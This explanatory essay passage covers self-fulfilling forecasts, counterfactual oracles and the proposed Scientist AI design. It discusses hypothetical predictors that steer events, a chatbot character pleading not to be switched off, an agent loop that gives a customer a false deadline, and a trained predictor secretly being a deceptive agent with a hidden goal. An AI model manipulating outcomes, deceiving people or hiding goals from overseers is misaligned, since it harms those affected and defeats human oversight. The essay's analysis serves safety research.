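Whether the newspaper publishes a forecast of 0.2 or 0.98, runs happen about as often as forecast. The 0.98 forecast gets a much better score because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. If the newspaper tries two systems on many similar banks and keeps the one with the lower loss, it will keep the one that causes runs, even if neither system has the goal of causing a run and nobody at the newspaper wants one.

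In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, the forecasts 0.2 and 0.98 are both performatively stable, since each is still right after publication, but only 0.98 is performatively optimal. Retraining doesn't necessarily lead to the optimal forecast. If a system starts by forecasting 0.3, runs will occur at a rate of 0.2 and its forecast will settle there, while a system that starts at 0.6 will settle at 0.98.

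The best-scoring forecast can even be wrong. Suppose instead that a forecast of p gives a run probability of 0.3 + 0.5p. Only a forecast of 0.6 matches the probability it produces, and its expected squared error is 0.24. A forecast of 1 produces a probability of 0.8, but its expected squared error is only 0.20. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every scoring rule that would strictly favour honesty if forecasts had no influence. If the forecast's influence is bounded, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as they like to a correct one, but only when there are two possible outcomes.

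Accuracy alone does not make a forecast good for the people it affects. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, in a particular statistical sense, no matter how the predictions influence them. But he also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke propose a "counterfactual oracle" to remove the reward for influencing events. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic process then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to the answer's accuracy. If people see the answer, the oracle gets no reward. Its best strategy is therefore to predict what will happen if nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that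 the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts disappears because what happens when people read the answer no longer affects the reward.

The oracle has no incentive to cause a bank run, but its answer can still cause one. If the probability of a run is 0.2 when nobody reads a forecast, the oracle will answer 0.2, and publishing that answer will do no harm. But if depositors are already nervous and the probability without a forecast is 0.6, the oracle will answer 0.6, and publishing that answer will raise the probability to 0.98.

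Armstrong and O'Rorke found a similar gap when they trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast affected profits. One company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and only a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones didn't.

For some questions, people want a forecast of what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a forecast of a future risk ought to be self-negating, because the purpose of the warning is to make people prevent the harm. But the design has practical drawbacks. To ask whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment in the cases where the answer stays hidden. And if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, the first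 may base its forecast on a world in which they read the second one's answer.

The 2025 Scientist AI proposal includes a similar device, in which users could ask what would happen if the system's output had no influence, for example because someone deleted it immediately. Bengio and colleagues warn that this fails if the assumption contradicts the training data. The assumption then has probability zero, which makes the conditional probability a ratio of 0/0, so any answer would satisfy the training objective.

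Another approach is to ask what would follow from each possible publication. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making forecasters compete, with one's gain equal to the other's loss, to give them an incentive to answer these conditional questions honestly. The training method has worked in a toy environment, but the paper leaves tests on real data to future work.

The 2026 paper also uses conditional questions. Its Predictor would estimate the probability of a run if the newspaper published 0.2 and if it published 0.98. The Predictor would treat publication as an intervention, so it could predict the effects of its own answers without being rewarded for causing them. The scaffold would then choose between the two self-consistent forecasts using written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. If no forecast were self-consistent, the scaffold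 could release the one with the smallest error.

The guardrail gives further protection by comparing the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it stays silent. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm. If the chance of a run is 0.2 when the system stays silent, the log-odds are −1.39. Publishing a forecast of 0.98 would raise them to 3.89, an increase of 5.28, which a sensible limit would block.

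This deals with the bank run as long as the Predictor is right about the effects of publication and nobody selects Predictors by their published record. The paper explicitly forbids choosing between versions by their errors after release. In practice, the newspaper would have to choose without the accuracy figures that most buyers would ask for.

Checking whether forecasts are accurate also can't show whether they steer events. The 2026 paper describes a number that goes up or down by one at each step. If a forecaster publishes any probability between 0.25 and 0.75 that the number will go up, that becomes the actual probability. The forecaster could publish 0.75 whenever the number is below 10, 0.25 whenever it is above 10, and 0.5 at 10. These probabilities would be right at every step, and they would keep pulling the number towards 10.

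Bengio and colleagues propose a formal condition, consequence-invariance, that rules this out. In this example, an invariant predictor must treat up and down as mirror images around zero, so it can't pull the number towards 10 from both sides. They acknowledge that the condition still allows the predictor to pull the number towards zero. They prove that the ideal posterior satisfies the condition, but they don't expect a partly trained Predictor to satisfy it. They require only that the training process have no built-in preference of this kind.

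### A character with aims

A language model trained on human text learns to predict what people write for all sorts of purposes. Suppose someone gives such a model the first half of a chat in which a swindler is persuading a pensioner to transfer her savings. An accurate prediction of the next message is one that a swindler would send. The model can produce that message without wanting money, but if the software around the model sends it to a real pensioner, she may still lose her savings.

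In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus called the network a simulator and distinguished it from the characters it simulates. Murray Shanahan and colleagues have similarly described chatbots as playing roles. If a chatbot begs people not to switch it off, the transcript shows how the character behaves but is weak evidence that the network has any interest in staying on. The character's messages could still do harm even if the network were proven to have no aims.

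The character that a predictive model simulates may not be human. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), asking a model for more impressive output means specifying a less likely situation, which adds to the risk from whatever the model simulates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the author of a research paper is a hostile AI. Suppose also that a human author would produce a paper as brilliant as the one requested once in a million attempts, and the AI once in a hundred. The odds are then about 10 to 1 that the AI wrote the brilliant paper, so an accurate predictor would probably write what a hostile AI would write.

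The 2026 design is meant to avoid this by answering questions about characters instead of writing their words. Someone could ask for the probability that the swindler sends a certain message, or that a claim in it is true. But Bengio and colleagues also argue that a good Predictor could recover ordinary next-token probabilities if asked, for each possible token, how likely the text is to continue with it. A harness that drew tokens from these probabilities would again write the swindler's messages, so the protection depends partly on the software that uses the answers.

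The argument doesn't extend to today's chat assistants. The 2026 paper points out that training on human feedback rewards answers for their effect on the people who judge them, the kind of signal the paper's design forbids. It also specifies that the Predictor should not start from an existing language model.

### A forecaster inside a loop

A short program can turn a forecaster into an agent. The program lists some possible actions, queries the forecaster for the probability that each will achieve a goal, carries out the one with the highest probability, includes the result in the next query and repeats.

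Suppose a shop tries to reduce refunds with a program that picks whichever action its predictor rates most likely to make a customer drop her claim. The predictor estimates a probability of 0.3 if the shop apologises, 0.5 if it offers a voucher and 0.9 if it gives her a false deadline. All three estimates may be correct, but the program will give her the false deadline. The predictor has no preference about refunds, and the aim of reducing them comes from the line of code that picks the highest number.

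Bengio and colleagues explained in 2025 that feeding Scientist AI's outputs and new observations back into its next question would turn it into an agent, so they would not do this if they wanted it to remain non-agentic. They also warned that merely asking it for action plans could bring back some of the dangers of goal-seeking. The 2026 paper states that a system may be agentic even if the Predictor inside it is not. It argues that the Predictor has no aims and leaves the safety of agents built on it to future work.

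Its defenders can reply that an aim written in code is easier to find and change than one hidden in a network's weights. The guardrail could also block the false deadline, but only if someone has listed misleading a customer as a harm. Bengio and colleagues say that choosing the right harm is an important and very difficult question, and they don't try to resolve it.

A limit on each answer may also fail to limit the total risk. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that adds less than 0.2 to the log-odds of harm, and each of 50 answers adds 0.1. If the effects add up, the probability of harm rises from 1 per cent to 60 per cent even though every answer passed. The 2026 paper acknowledges that acceptable answers can combine in this way, and separately requires the whole series to stay within a safe limit.

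Developers also face commercial pressure to build agents. Gwern Branwen, an essayist, argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete tool AIs because they would be more useful and could learn better by choosing their own actions. The 2026 paper answers a similar objection by arguing that the scaffold can run searches, query databases and use other tools while the Predictor stays disinterested. This shows how a system could act without training the Predictor on the results of its actions, but not that it would do as well as an agent trained on those results. The paper's argument would not cover a Predictor trained that way.

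### What training for prediction leaves open

Even if nobody puts the predictor in a loop, its training doesn't fully determine what it computes. Two networks could give the same answer to every training question even if one only estimates probabilities and the other also checks whether a false answer would serve some goal, but finds none that would during training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists this among the risks of relying on a predictive model, since an apparent predictor may be a deceptive agent. The experiments on rhymes show that next-word training can produce internal processes that nobody specified, although planning a rhyme is very different from having a hidden goal.

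In 2025, Bengio and colleagues replied that hidden goals make a theory longer, and their method favours short theories. Each extra bit halves a theory's starting probability, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. A network with limited computing power would also lose accuracy elsewhere if it used some of that power for scheming.

The penalty on longer theories is a good reason to doubt that the ideal posterior would favour a theory with a hidden agenda that explains nothing in the data. But a trained network only approximates that posterior, and training might easily find a network with a hidden goal even if the corresponding theory is long. They acknowledge that this threat needs more research.

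The 2026 paper addresses this gap by also considering imperfect Predictors. It argues that a hidden goal would be dangerous only if it produced a coordinated pattern of errors on questions about harm, that few Predictors at any level of loss have such a pattern, and that nothing in training directly favors them. The paper says it only partly solves the problem of extracting all of a network's knowledge, because some of the network's internal information may never appear in its explanations.

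Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the claim that dangerous networks are rare by training networks from many random starting points, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim. But if 300 randomly chosen networks all proved safe, that would suggest only that the dangerous share is below about 1 per cent, which wouldn't prove the claim because the argument depends on a far smaller share.
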